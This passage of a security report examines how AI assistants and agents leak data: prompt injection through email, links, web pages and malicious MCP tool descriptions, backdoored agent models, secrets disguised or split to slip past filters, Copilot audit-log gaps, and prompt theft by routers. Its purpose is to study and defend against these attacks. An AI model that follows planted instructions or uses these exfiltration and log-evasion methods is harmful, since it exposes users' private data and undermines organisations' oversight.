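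Reddy and Gujral set out which steps of EchoLeak they expect various defences to stop. They expect either a strict content security policy or a proxy that fetches only images the operator has approved and signed to stop the final, automatic request. They do not expect labelling untrusted text or preferring internal sources to stop it without other measures. These expectations are based on reasoning, not measurement. One sentence in the paper refers to "our tests", but they say elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

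### Keeping outside text and private data apart

Gruss thinks the basic flaw is that agents process trusted and untrusted text together, and that a lasting fix requires redesigning either the models or the software around them. The smallest such change is to mark outside text with tags and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. Ye and colleagues found that models do not reliably respect such tags, so this makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

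A firmer version applies before the model reads anything. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it, a rule that ordinary software can enforce. An employee who asked about the factory closure would then get an answer from the memo, and the attacker's email would never enter the context. They acknowledge that Copilot might miss relevant information. The loss would be large for anyone who works mainly with customers and suppliers. The rule also fails if an employee asks Copilot to compare an outsider's email with an internal document, which is a reasonable request.

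Neither version would have prevented SearchLeak. The attacker's text arrived where the user's own query belongs, so a model that followed every tag would still have treated it as the user's instruction. A simpler remedy would be for Copilot to show the text of any query that came from a link and wait for the user to approve it, though this would not help users who approve without reading.

Two research designs, CaMeL (from Google and ETH Zurich) and FIDES (from Microsoft), control what happens to data after the model has read it. In CaMeL, one model receives the user's request but not the untrusted documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model reads the documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before any step that would send data elsewhere. FIDES labels data by how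 confidential it is and how far its source can be trusted, and checks the labels before the agent acts.

If Copilot had worked this way, the memo's confidential label would have carried over to the answer, and a rule against sending confidential data to outside addresses would have blocked the request whatever the attacker got the model to write. The same rule would have worked against SearchLeak, because it doesn't depend on who gave the instruction. But the policy would have to count displaying an image as sending data, because in both attacks Copilot only wrote an answer, and a policy that checked only tool calls would have allowed it. The policy would also have to cover where the data goes after its first destination, since Teams and Bing are not outside addresses to Microsoft.

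These designs limit the assistant most on tasks where it must read an untrusted document to find out what to do. If a user asks Copilot to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the planner can't write a plan because it can't read the email. Someone also has to decide which data may go where, which will be hard in an organisation that has never done this for its shared folders. If the policy is too strict, the system will keep asking users to approve exceptions, and people who see many such requests a day tend to approve them without reading them.

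## Leaks through an agent's tool calls

In the two Copilot attacks, the victim's browser sent the data out when it loaded an image. An agent can send data out itself while still working on a task. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments, such as the words to search for or the web address to open. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model may repeat this many times before it answers, and the user may see little of these steps.

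Anything in the context window can end up in a tool call's arguments. Suppose an employee asks an agent to check the factory memo against a supplier's website, and an attacker has put instructions on the site. The agent could open a web address that contains a sentence from the memo, get a harmless page back, and then write the comparison the employee wanted, so reviewing the answer wouldn't reveal the leak.

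### Requests from the provider's servers

*ShadowLeak*, a 2025 report by the security company Radware, describes an attack of this kind on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail. As in EchoLeak, the attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open. When the victim asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent read the attacker's email along with a genuine one about a new employee. It then sent the employee's name and home address to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them.

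The researchers needed several attempts to reach this result. The agent refused plain requests to send personal data, and at one stage it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware reports that the final version worked every time, but does not say how many times it ran the test. In that version, the agent disguised the details before adding them to the address, so the software that made the request received no readable name that it might have blocked.

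The request came from OpenAI's servers, because Deep Research runs there. The victim's computer exchanged data only with ChatGPT. A company that decrypted and stored all its network traffic would find the employee's question and the finished report, but no connection to the attacker's server. Software that monitors laptops or browsers would miss the connection for the same reason.

Only OpenAI and the attacker could have recorded the full address. Google could have recorded that ChatGPT read the mailbox, but the victim had asked ChatGPT to do that. An organisation investigating such a leak would have to ask OpenAI what records it had kept.

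ChatGPT restricted the addresses from which it would load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware says the same method would work through other sources Deep Research can read, such as shared files, calendars and chat messages, but it demonstrated the method only with Gmail.

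Anthropic had designed Claude's web_fetch tool, which opens web pages, to prevent this. According to the documentation from the tool's release that September, quoted in Willison (2025), Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier search or fetch results. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so an attacker can't get around it by manipulating the model. Under the same rule, Deep Research could not have opened an address containing the employee's details, because the agent wrote that address itself.

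But the rule also permitted links on a page Claude had already fetched, and Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this. Paul built a site of linked pages on which Claude's choice of links depended on the data it had about the user. Claude did not compose any of the addresses, but Paul could work out the data from the order in which Claude opened them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

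The software worked as documented, and the documentation had warned that some risk remained. Choosing one of n links can convey up to log₂ n bits, whoever wrote the links. Eight choices among 16 links can convey 32 bits, enough to single out one person among four billion. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. It then stopped web_fetch from following links on pages it had already fetched. Claude can still choose among search results, but those would be much harder for an attacker to control.

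Paul's attack would be difficult to reconstruct from an outbound log. Each request was a visit to an ordinary-looking page, so an investigator would need the whole sequence. Paul's site also showed its malicious text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. An investigator who later opened the same address in a browser would see something else, and would need a copy of the page as Claude received it to explain what Claude did.

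### Tools from untrustworthy developers

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets any developer publish a tool with a name and a written description. The agent reads the description to decide when to use the tool and what to pass to it. The developer of a malicious tool can therefore use the description to put text into the context window of any agent that has the tool installed. In April 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that such a description could make an agent leak a user's conversation history.

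*ContextLeak*, published in August 2026, reports a way to automate writing these descriptions. The researchers simulated 800 users, each with a request, some earlier conversation and three to five ordinary tools. A small language model, Qwen-3-8B, proposed names and descriptions for a malicious tool, and the researchers tried each proposal on an agent. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusted it to write proposals that scored higher. A proposal scored 0 if the agent ignored the tool. If the agent chose the tool, the proposal scored 1, plus up to 1 more depending on how closely the arguments the agent passed to it matched the user's context.

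They then tested the results on 200 new simulated users. When the target was the conversation history, the agent chose the malicious tool for 89% of users, and the text it passed on had a similarity score of 0.85, where 1 is an exact copy. The descriptions also worked on six models not used in the training. GPT-5.1, for example, chose the tool for 67% of users, with a similarity score of 0.91.

The researchers also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, offering it 20 tools, one of them malicious. It chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases and then passed on most of the target text. The lower rate might be due to the model, the product around it or the longer list of tools. The longer list is a possible cause because the attack also became less effective on the simulated users as the number of tools grew.

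These figures assume that the user has already installed the tool. The attack also had a drawback, because the agent usually called the malicious tool first and then called no others. It would therefore leak the conversation so far, but not a memo that it had yet to open, and the user might notice that the task was unfinished. The attack in *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by disguising the leak as a routine logging step after the agent's last legitimate tool call. It worked in 63% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and service, and usually had almost no effect on the user's task.

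Checking tool descriptions before installation did not help much. In the *ContextLeak* tests, four detectors, including one built for MCP tools, missed between 97% and 100% of 200 malicious descriptions. The detectors look for suspicious instructions, but these descriptions read like ordinary technical documentation.

Two models trained to resist injected instructions chose the malicious tool much less often. The researchers say this is mainly because the training made the models worse at using tools, but their evidence is weak. Without any attack, the original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, picked the right tool only 18% of the time, and the two resistant versions did so 15% and 17% of the time.

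Another option is to check the arguments before the tool receives them, but many legitimate tools need context. A translation tool has to receive the text it translates, so a filter that blocked the factory memo would also stop the employee from getting a translation. The arguments are still the best evidence after a leak, because the company that runs the agent can record them wherever the tool runs.

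### A model with a backdoor

Zhang and Pei trained backdoored agents that could leak data without a malicious page or tool. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a free model advertised as a specialist in some field, and people download it and run it themselves. They trained three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters for three groups of users: livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI.

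In every configuration, the backdoor worked at least 94% of the time when a question contained the trigger. On 5,000 ordinary questions, it activated by mistake at most 1.2% of the time. The models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a company that tested a model's general ability before adopting it would probably not notice the backdoor.

The attacker's server can also reply with text that leads the agent to draw more information out of the user. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns would yield about 7.8 of ten personal details from a fully cooperative user. The estimate falls to about 2.6 if there is only an even chance at each turn that the user continues and the trigger stays active. They describe both figures as upper bounds calculated from separate tests, not measured in real conversations. The first figure still looks too high, because their printed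 formula gives roughly 5 to 6.5 details for the cooperative user, depending on which filter the attacker's replies have to pass.

All the user data was synthetic. The attack works only against an agent that has both a store of personal information and largely unrestricted access to outside servers. The two security filters tested examined the text coming back from searches but not the requests going out.

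An organisation that runs such a model on its own computers is in a better position than ShadowLeak's victims, because the request leaves from its own network. Zhang and Pei counted an attack as successful when the model's tool calls included a read of stored user data followed by a request to the attacker's server. An investigator with complete tool-call records could look for the same sequence, but would not know the attacker's address in advance, and uncompromised agents also look up a user's details before searching the web.

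### What checks on answers and requests missed

Screening an agent's answers before users see them can miss most of these leaks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in web pages, asked an agent to summarise each page, and recorded what reached a server that stood in for the attacker's. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and its final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. In 120 runs on pages without planted instructions, the agent never contacted the server.

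The 88% comes from tests of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in conditions that favoured the attacker, so it is not an estimate of the rate for commercial products. The secret was already in the context window, and the system prompt explained only how to call tools. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the study did not test any. The finding about the answers is more likely to apply to commercial products, because a summary of a page would not normally mention a request the agent made while preparing it.

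The agent could also send the secret in four pieces. This made the attack less reliable, but each request contained only a few characters, which would mean little to anyone inspecting requests one at a time.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested whether a model would refuse planted instructions to send out a secret and whether a filter on outgoing requests would help. When the instructions were overt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did not leak the secret in any of 200 trials. When the instructions made sending the secret look like a routine part of the task, it leaked in 40% of trials overall and in every trial with two versions of the wording. Five of the six models tested leaked far more often under the reworded instructions.

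Rahman and Kim's first filter searched outgoing requests for the secret and stopped it when the agent sent it as plain text. The filter stopped none of the leaks when the agent followed planted instructions to disguise the secret first. Rahman and Kim then extended the filter to undo every disguise they had used. It caught all of those, but one of three new disguises got past it every time.

A separate model did better when its only job was to check pages for instructions to disclose a secret. It flagged all 80 reworded attacks and no clean pages. However, the researchers had told it what kind of instruction to look for, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

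They also tried the reworded attacks on the ChatGPT product and saw no leak in 48 trials, but they do not know what stopped the attacks. They counted a leak only if the secret appeared in the visible reply, so the result is little evidence of what the product might send out through a tool.

Both studies compared defences. The figures below are the share of trials in which the secret leaked or, for Lan and colleagues, in which the agent reached the attacker's server.

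| Defence | Lan and colleagues | Rahman and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.2% |
| Security warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 0% or 48.8%, depending on its wording |
| Separating outside text from instructions | 100% | 38.8% |
| Model trained to resist injections | Not tested | 32.5% |
| Allowlist of destinations | 0% | 0% |
| Separate models for planning and reading | Not tested | 0% |

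Rahman and Kim tested the warning on GPT-4o. A policy that forbade the model to send the secret "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, but a policy that listed specific forbidden actions without that phrase let 48.8% through.

Their other figures come from a tool-using agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. They warn against ranking the three results between 21% and 39%, because each comes from a single run, and identical runs of another set-up gave 31.9% and 40%. All three are far above the zeros for the allowlist and for separate models. The design with separate models is a simplified version of CaMeL, in which the model that reads the page never has the secret. It still produced an acceptable summary in nine out of ten runs, but the task was easy for this design because the plan did not depend on the page's content.

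Lan and colleagues' filters on the content of requests also cut leaks to zero, but that result is hard to interpret because, with one filter on, the agent stopped trying to send the secret. The researchers suggest that the model avoided requests the filter would catch, but they do not explain how it could have known about the filter.

### What a destination allowlist prevents

An allowlist is a list of the sites an agent may contact, and the software refuses every other request. The software doesn't examine the content of requests, so disguising the secret or splitting it into pieces doesn't get it past the allowlist. The allowlist's zeros in the table follow almost by definition, since the attacker's server was not on the list. A short allowlist would also have stopped ShadowLeak and Paul's attack on web_fetch, because both required the agent to contact a server the attacker controlled.

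An agent that can contact only approved sites can still leak data if an attacker can use one of those sites too. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes two examples found by the security firm PromptArmor. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could by default contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's service for developers. The researchers had the agent upload the victim's files there using the attacker's account key, so the attacker could download them. Google's coding tool Antigravity let its browser visit a public service that records whatever anyone sends it.

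A permitted site may also forward a request elsewhere, as Microsoft's own services did in the Copilot attacks, so the software has to check every address in a chain of redirects. An allowlist offers no protection against a malicious tool the user has installed if the tool's server is on the list so that the tool can work.

How much an allowlist hinders an agent depends on what the agent is for. An agent that files expense claims may need to contact only three systems, in which case an allowlist wouldn't hinder it. Deep Research would be of little use if it could read only approved sites. One compromise is to let an agent use the open web until it reads something confidential, then apply the allowlist for the rest of the session. Zhang and Pei recommend a similar separation, though they did not test it. Under their proposal, an agent would need special permission to both read private memory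 and contact an arbitrary server.

### What to record for each tool call

For each call, the log should record the full destination, including any redirects, and the account or key the agent used. In the Claude Cowork case, a log of site names would show an Anthropic product contacting Anthropic. Only the key would show that the files went into someone else's account.

The log should also include the arguments exactly as the model wrote them, because an investigator needs the original text to try to recover a secret that was disguised or split into pieces. It should include blocked requests too. In Lan and colleagues' test of the allowlist, the agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, and an investigator would have learned from each blocked attempt that the session contained malicious instructions.

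A company that doesn't want another copy of its secrets in a log can store a fingerprint of the arguments instead. The fingerprint is a short value computed from the text, and changing even one character of the text changes it. If a copy of the attacker's records turns up later, the company can compute the fingerprint of each request in it and look for a match. But a fingerprint can't show that a request contained one sentence from the factory memo, because the request's fingerprint won't resemble the memo's. Investigators also can't use a fingerprint to recover text that was disguised. If the secret is short, such as a PIN, a thief who obtained the log could compute the fingerprint of every possible value until one matched, unless the company had mixed a secret key into the calculation. Full arguments in a store that few people can open are more useful, and fingerprints are a fallback for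 data the company can't risk copying.

Finally, the log should include the web pages, emails, tool descriptions and company files the agent read before the call, exactly as it received them. If a complete record contains no instructions from an attacker, a backdoor becomes a more plausible explanation.

When the agent runs on a provider's servers, the customer can't collect most of the tool call records by itself. Before an incident, the customer needs to find out whether the provider records the destination, arguments and retrieved text of each call, and whether it will hand over those records.

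## The file accesses missing from Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so organisations that use it depend on Microsoft for a record of what Copilot read. Microsoft's audit log covers Copilot automatically in any organisation that has turned auditing on. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit record listing any file. Microsoft fixed the fault in August without telling its customers.

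### What a Copilot audit record contains

Copilot normally produces one record for each question a user asks, covering the question and any answers to it. Microsoft documents these main fields, among others:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| User and time | Who used Copilot, and when |
| Application | Where they used it, such as Word, Outlook or Teams |
| Messages | An ID for the question and for each answer, and a flag for a detected jailbreak attempt |
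| AccessedResources | Each file, email or other item Copilot accessed, with its name, location and sensitivity label, and the action Copilot took, such as read or modify |
| Contexts | The document, chat or meeting in which the user was working |
| Plugins | The extensions available to Copilot, with a marker if it searched the web |

A sensitivity label is a category such as "confidential" that an organisation attaches to a document. If the factory memo had one, an investigator who didn't know the file names could still look for every Copilot session that accessed confidential material.

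By February 2026 Microsoft had added three fields to the list it published in November 2025. One shows whether each access succeeded or failed. Microsoft had mentioned an access status in another guide in December, so records may have included it before the main list did. Another field marks any item in which Microsoft's software detected an indirect prompt injection. The third identifies computing capacity in Fabric, Microsoft's data-analysis service, and has little bearing on leaks.

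The injection field could save an investigator a lot of work, because it identifies the email or document that carried the instructions. But it would presumably not flag an email that got past Microsoft's classifier, as the one in EchoLeak did, and the jailbreak flag has the same weakness.

The record identifies the prompt and the response but doesn't contain their text. Microsoft does not currently use the record's field for message size, so an investigator can't tell from the record whether Copilot returned one sentence or ten pages. A Microsoft employee posting as davidrobbins (2026) explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that the text is in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Investigators can search it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence. Microsoft also offers a viewer that shows prompts and responses to staff with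 the right permissions, if the organisation's policies allow it.

Microsoft says these stored copies include what the user typed and the text, links and references in Copilot's answer, but it does not mention the passages Copilot retrieved. After an attack like EchoLeak, the investigator might therefore have to find the attacker's email separately, and someone may have deleted it by then.

Copilot stores its "memories", the details it saves about a user for later conversations, in another hidden folder. Deleting a conversation does not delete a memory derived from it, and an order to preserve a mailbox for legal proceedings does not protect the memories in it. If Copilot had saved a memory about the factory closure, an investigator who searched only the conversations would miss it.

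### Summaries that left no file name

In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman describes discovering by accident that the audit log was unreliable, while testing a product feature that relied on it. Normally, when he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log listed that file. When he asked for a summary without a link to the file, Copilot still wrote the summary, but the file did not appear in the log.

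According to Korman, this worked on any file, including files the user had never accessed through Copilot. The flaw let an employee who already had permission to read a file do so without leaving a record, for example before moving to a competitor. It did not give anyone new access, because Copilot still applied the user's permissions.

Korman also says that file names sometimes went missing by chance, which is how he found the problem. This claim is more serious for most organisations, because file names would be missing from logs even where nobody was hiding anything. It is also harder to verify. Korman could not provide a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had shortened his chat history, and nobody has published an estimate of how often such cases occurred.

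Korman calls the resulting log "empty". *AI assistant* (heise online, 2025) describes an empty log entry, and *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 IT Pros) describes a record that lacked the name of the file. If the record still existed, an investigator could see when the employee had used Copilot, but that would not have helped much, since a request to polish a paragraph or explain a formula may also produce a record with no files in it.

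In a sample record from Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, a user has asked Copilot something in Word while working on a document about elephants. The AccessedResources list is empty, and the document appears only under Contexts. An investigator who looked only at AccessedResources could easily miss it. The sample dates from December 2023, and current records may differ, but an investigator should check both fields.

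Microsoft has not said publicly why the names were missing. Copilot's software may have compiled the list of files from the links in the answer rather than recording each file as Copilot opened it, but this is a guess.

If the guess is right, outsiders could have exploited the flaw too. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to cite it, which might also have kept the email out of the audit log. Copilot was vulnerable to EchoLeak in early 2025, when the logging flaw probably already existed. However, Korman's account concerns files, and nobody has published a test with email.

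### An earlier warning

Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, had raised the problem a year before him, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, reported Bargury's claim that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a demonstration of reading sensitive content "without leaving a trace". Korman treats his finding and Bargury's as the same issue, as does Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*.

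Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack its products to find weaknesses, knew about his presentations. He also praised the company's security work on Copilot and said his team had found ten protective mechanisms in Copilot. It is not clear whether he reported the logging flaw separately from the talk. Microsoft may have overlooked the flaw among the talk's more dramatic demonstrations, or it may have decided that fixing it was not urgent.

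If the two findings do concern the same flaw, it lasted at least a year. Heise says attackers and industrial spies probably adopted the method after the 2024 talk. That is plausible, but heise offers no evidence. Such evidence would normally come from the audit log, which the method left incomplete.

### Microsoft's reasons for saying nothing

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft as soon as he found it. On 7 July Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing", meaning its staff were trying to confirm the problem. Three days later, Korman found that Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the report was still marked "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

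Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs when customers need to take action to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. But Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to do. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". On a call on 14 August, it confirmed that it did not plan to disclose the flaw in any other way.

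The second reason does fit the 2024 policy, as Korman accepts. It also fits Microsoft's treatment of SearchLeak, a critical flaw that received a CVE. One argument for having a threshold is that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws that require no action from them, as Microsoft acknowledged in 2024. But Microsoft addressed that problem in the same announcement by letting customers filter out the CVEs for such flaws.

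Korman objects to the threshold itself. Under the CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted in its announcement, a supplier should assign a CVE if a flaw could cause significant harm or if it "requires action or risk assessment" by someone else. The word "should" leaves a supplier some discretion, but Korman argues that customers did have a risk to assess, because their audit logs might be wrong and some customers rely on them in lawsuits or to comply with health-privacy law.

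He has the better argument here. An automatic fix usually leaves the customer with nothing to do, but it doesn't correct the records a faulty log has already produced, and the customer may rely on those in an investigation years later. Microsoft could have warned customers without issuing a CVE. It regularly sends administrators notices about much smaller matters, including one that October about additions to the audit log (Microsoft's *MC1169075*, 2025). With a similar notice giving the affected dates, customers would have known which records to be careful with.

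### Whether the repair worked

Office 365 IT Pros tested the fix by asking Copilot to find and summarise a document about the audit problem without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record included the files Copilot had reviewed. The copy of the conversation stored in the mailbox also listed them, apparently for the first time. The test covered only one request, but it is reasonable evidence that Microsoft had repaired the fault Korman described.

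The same article mentions a drawback of fuller records that the law firm Redgrave had raised. In a lawsuit, the other side could demand every file Copilot consulted for an employee as potentially relevant. Copilot may have opened some of those files only briefly, and the employee may never have seen them. A complete log may therefore increase an organisation's legal costs, though the organisation might be unable to tell what happened if the log is incomplete.

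### What a missing record proves

Suppose the factory memo had leaked in early July 2025, and the audit log listed it in twelve employees' Copilot sessions. A thirteenth employee had asked Copilot to summarize the memo without linking to it, so the log didn't list the memo in that session. An investigator who trusted the log would question the twelve and rule out the thirteenth, who may have been the only one trying to avoid detection.

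How much a missing record proves depends on how likely the log was to capture the access. Let p be the probability, before anyone checks the log, that a particular employee had Copilot read the memo. Let c be the probability that the log would name the memo if the employee had done so. If the log never lists an access that did not happen, the probability that the employee had Copilot read the memo, given that the record is missing, is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

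If p is 50% and the log captures 99% of accesses, a missing record reduces the probability to about 1%, which nearly clears the employee. If the log captures 60%, the probability is still about 29%. But c was close to zero for someone who knew how to keep the file name out of the log, even if the log captured nearly all ordinary accesses. For that person, whom the investigator most wanted to find, a missing record would leave the probability at about 50%.

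The repair changed only new records, so an investigator who finds no record of Copilot reading the memo for an employee before 18 August 2025 can't conclude that it never did. The flaw doesn't make records that do name the memo less reliable, because it left names out and, as far as anyone has reported, did not add false ones.

The conversations in employees' mailboxes can fill part of the gap. Even if the audit record did not name the file, Copilot's summary of the memo would be there unless the organisation's retention settings had deleted it. The investigator would have to search the mailboxes of everyone allowed to read the memo, not just the twelve employees in the log. A keyword search could also miss a summary that used different words.

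### Searching for the wrong event

An investigator can also miss Copilot's accesses in a complete log by searching for the wrong kind of event. Opening a document in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, normally creates a FileAccessed event, but when Copilot reads the document for a user, the log contains a CopilotInteraction record instead.

Microsoft intended this, and Korman agrees with it, because the user did not open the file. The distinction also helps an investigator, since someone who opened the memo could have read all of it, while someone who asked Copilot about it may have seen two sentences. But a search for FileAccessed events alone would find only the employees who opened the memo themselves. To find those who asked Copilot about it, the investigator must also search the Copilot records for any that list the memo.

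Other AI products have their own record types. To get audit records of its employees' use of non-Microsoft AI tools, an organisation has to turn on a separate service, billed by the number of records. If it had not done so, the log might contain no record of an employee pasting the memo into an outside chatbot.

Another event, CopilotResponseExported, records when a user copies or exports Copilot's answer. It could help investigators distinguish the employee who copied the paragraph about the factory from others who only read it, but it would not show where the employee pasted the text.

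### Unlogged changes to agents

The log also left out some changes to the settings of AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests of Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product organisations use to build their own agents. Microsoft's documentation listed the administrative actions the audit log was supposed to record. In late August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for the records to appear.

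The log recorded the agent's creation but not four of the later actions: changing how users sign in, changing the agent's conversation logging, sharing the agent with colleagues, and publishing a new version. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users and turned off its conversation logging without leaving a record of either change. That person could then have questioned the agent from outside the organisation without leaving a CopilotInteraction record, which Microsoft creates only when the user has signed in. Datadog presents this as a possible attack and does not report anyone carrying it out.

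Datadog reported the problem on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important", and was logging all four actions by early October. Datadog had also reported a fifth missing event, but Microsoft said this was intended behavior and corrected the documentation.

In November Datadog tested again and found that two of the four actions, the changes to sign-in and to conversation logging, no longer appeared reliably. An attacker would have most reason to hide these two. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix. In January one of the two events appeared some of the time, and in March Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. The fault may depend on something particular to Datadog's set-up, but neither company has identified any such cause. If it does, other customers might never see the fault.

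For periods when these records are missing, Datadog suggests searching for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and other activity there, such as the creation or deletion of agents. This can show who was using the product at the time, but not which settings they changed. Investigators also need to know when Microsoft began recording each type of action. According to Microsoft, the log began covering some agent-management actions in the company's main administration website only between late October and mid-November 2025, so investigators can't tell from the lack of an earlier record whether an administrator took one of those actions.

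Customers can run the same kind of test by performing a known action, waiting a day and looking for the record. They would need to repeat it, because an organisation that tested Copilot Studio's logging only in October 2025 could have concluded that the problem was over. Dated results from regular tests would give a later investigator some idea of when the log was working. Regular tests could still miss a fault like the one Korman found, which appeared reliably only when the user asked for a summary in a particular way.

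## Leaks that need no jailbreak

Even a complete log of what an assistant read can show nothing wrong if the text leaked somewhere else. Suppose the company with the factory memo uses a model that another firm runs. The prompt-and-response log shows employees asking about the closure and the assistant answering only people cleared to know. The outbound log shows only the usual requests to that firm. But those requests contained parts of the memo, and anyone who could read them there could have copied them.

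### The companies that handle a prompt

A company may use a router, a service such as OpenRouter that offers hundreds of models through one account. The router passes each request to a host, a firm that runs the chosen model, and some hosts pass it on again. Resellers also compete for requests in marketplaces, some of which send the work to the lowest bidder, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Every company that handles the request can normally read the full prompt.

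Several of the systems that handle a request may also keep it. According to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*, a request can remain in temporary logs, caches, and records for debugging or detecting abuse. Ramp's *Router*, a service like OpenRouter, openly records prompts, answers and tool calls by default and keeps them for a year. A customer can turn recording off, but this does not delete what Ramp has already stored.

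Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts or answers after processing them. Customers usually cannot check whether a provider keeps this promise.

### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the cybersecurity company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million test prompts containing canaries, which are unique fake secrets. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore as saying that any attempt to use a canary would mean someone had seen the original prompt.

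The canaries included one-time web addresses, fake logins, and keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty, so the team could watch what a thief did with the keys. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, citing an Ars Technica article, reports that Moore put each canary in only one request to one provider. When someone used a canary, the team could look up which prompt had contained it, as well as the model the prompt was for and the route it had taken.

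The team mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages that one service had passed on from another and by observing which systems fetched images. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the team could not identify.

### Stolen keys

Dragos found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosts. In the worst case, attackers took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some within hours and eventually used the keys to send AWS tens of thousands of requests. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and added their own user accounts so they could return. According to Under30CEO, none of the three hosts knew of the problem until Dragos told them.

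Some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the host had rejected before the model ran, so nobody could have tricked the model into repeating them. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying requests at the entry point to the host's systems. If so, they almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, as Dragos says, but the canaries cannot identify those customers.

In November the attackers' tools included ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to look for security weaknesses. Amazon separately observed attackers who were probably using ARTEX to steal keys from AI routers and similar software, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Anyone can download ARTEX, so its use in both cases is weak evidence that the same people were responsible.

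### Resellers and privacy settings

Several resellers on one marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging features. To find out which resellers were responsible for leaks, Moore sent the same request for the same model through different resellers, with different canaries each time, and watched which canaries someone used.

ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* reports similar results from an earlier test. Of the 28 paid and 400 free routers tested, 17 (4%) accessed planted AWS accounts. Most of the routers were free, so the rate is weak evidence about the services that large companies use.

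Moore also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had opened web addresses from his prompts. They did this for more than half of the requests he sent to the laboratory's models between July and October, and for about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. These settings did not prevent the visits, but they did not necessarily cause the higher share, because the marked requests may have taken different routes.

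Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, a short second-hand note, names the laboratory as MiniMax. Someone opened certain addresses months after Moore's only request containing them, so somebody had kept the text. An opened address alone doesn't prove storage, let alone bad intent, because some software automatically fetches any link it receives. One address turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

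### How the providers explained it

OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three hosts, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model services until they pass new checks, and adopted Moore's method for its own tests. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reported that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the hosts. But ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name them as Together AI, Phala and Novita.

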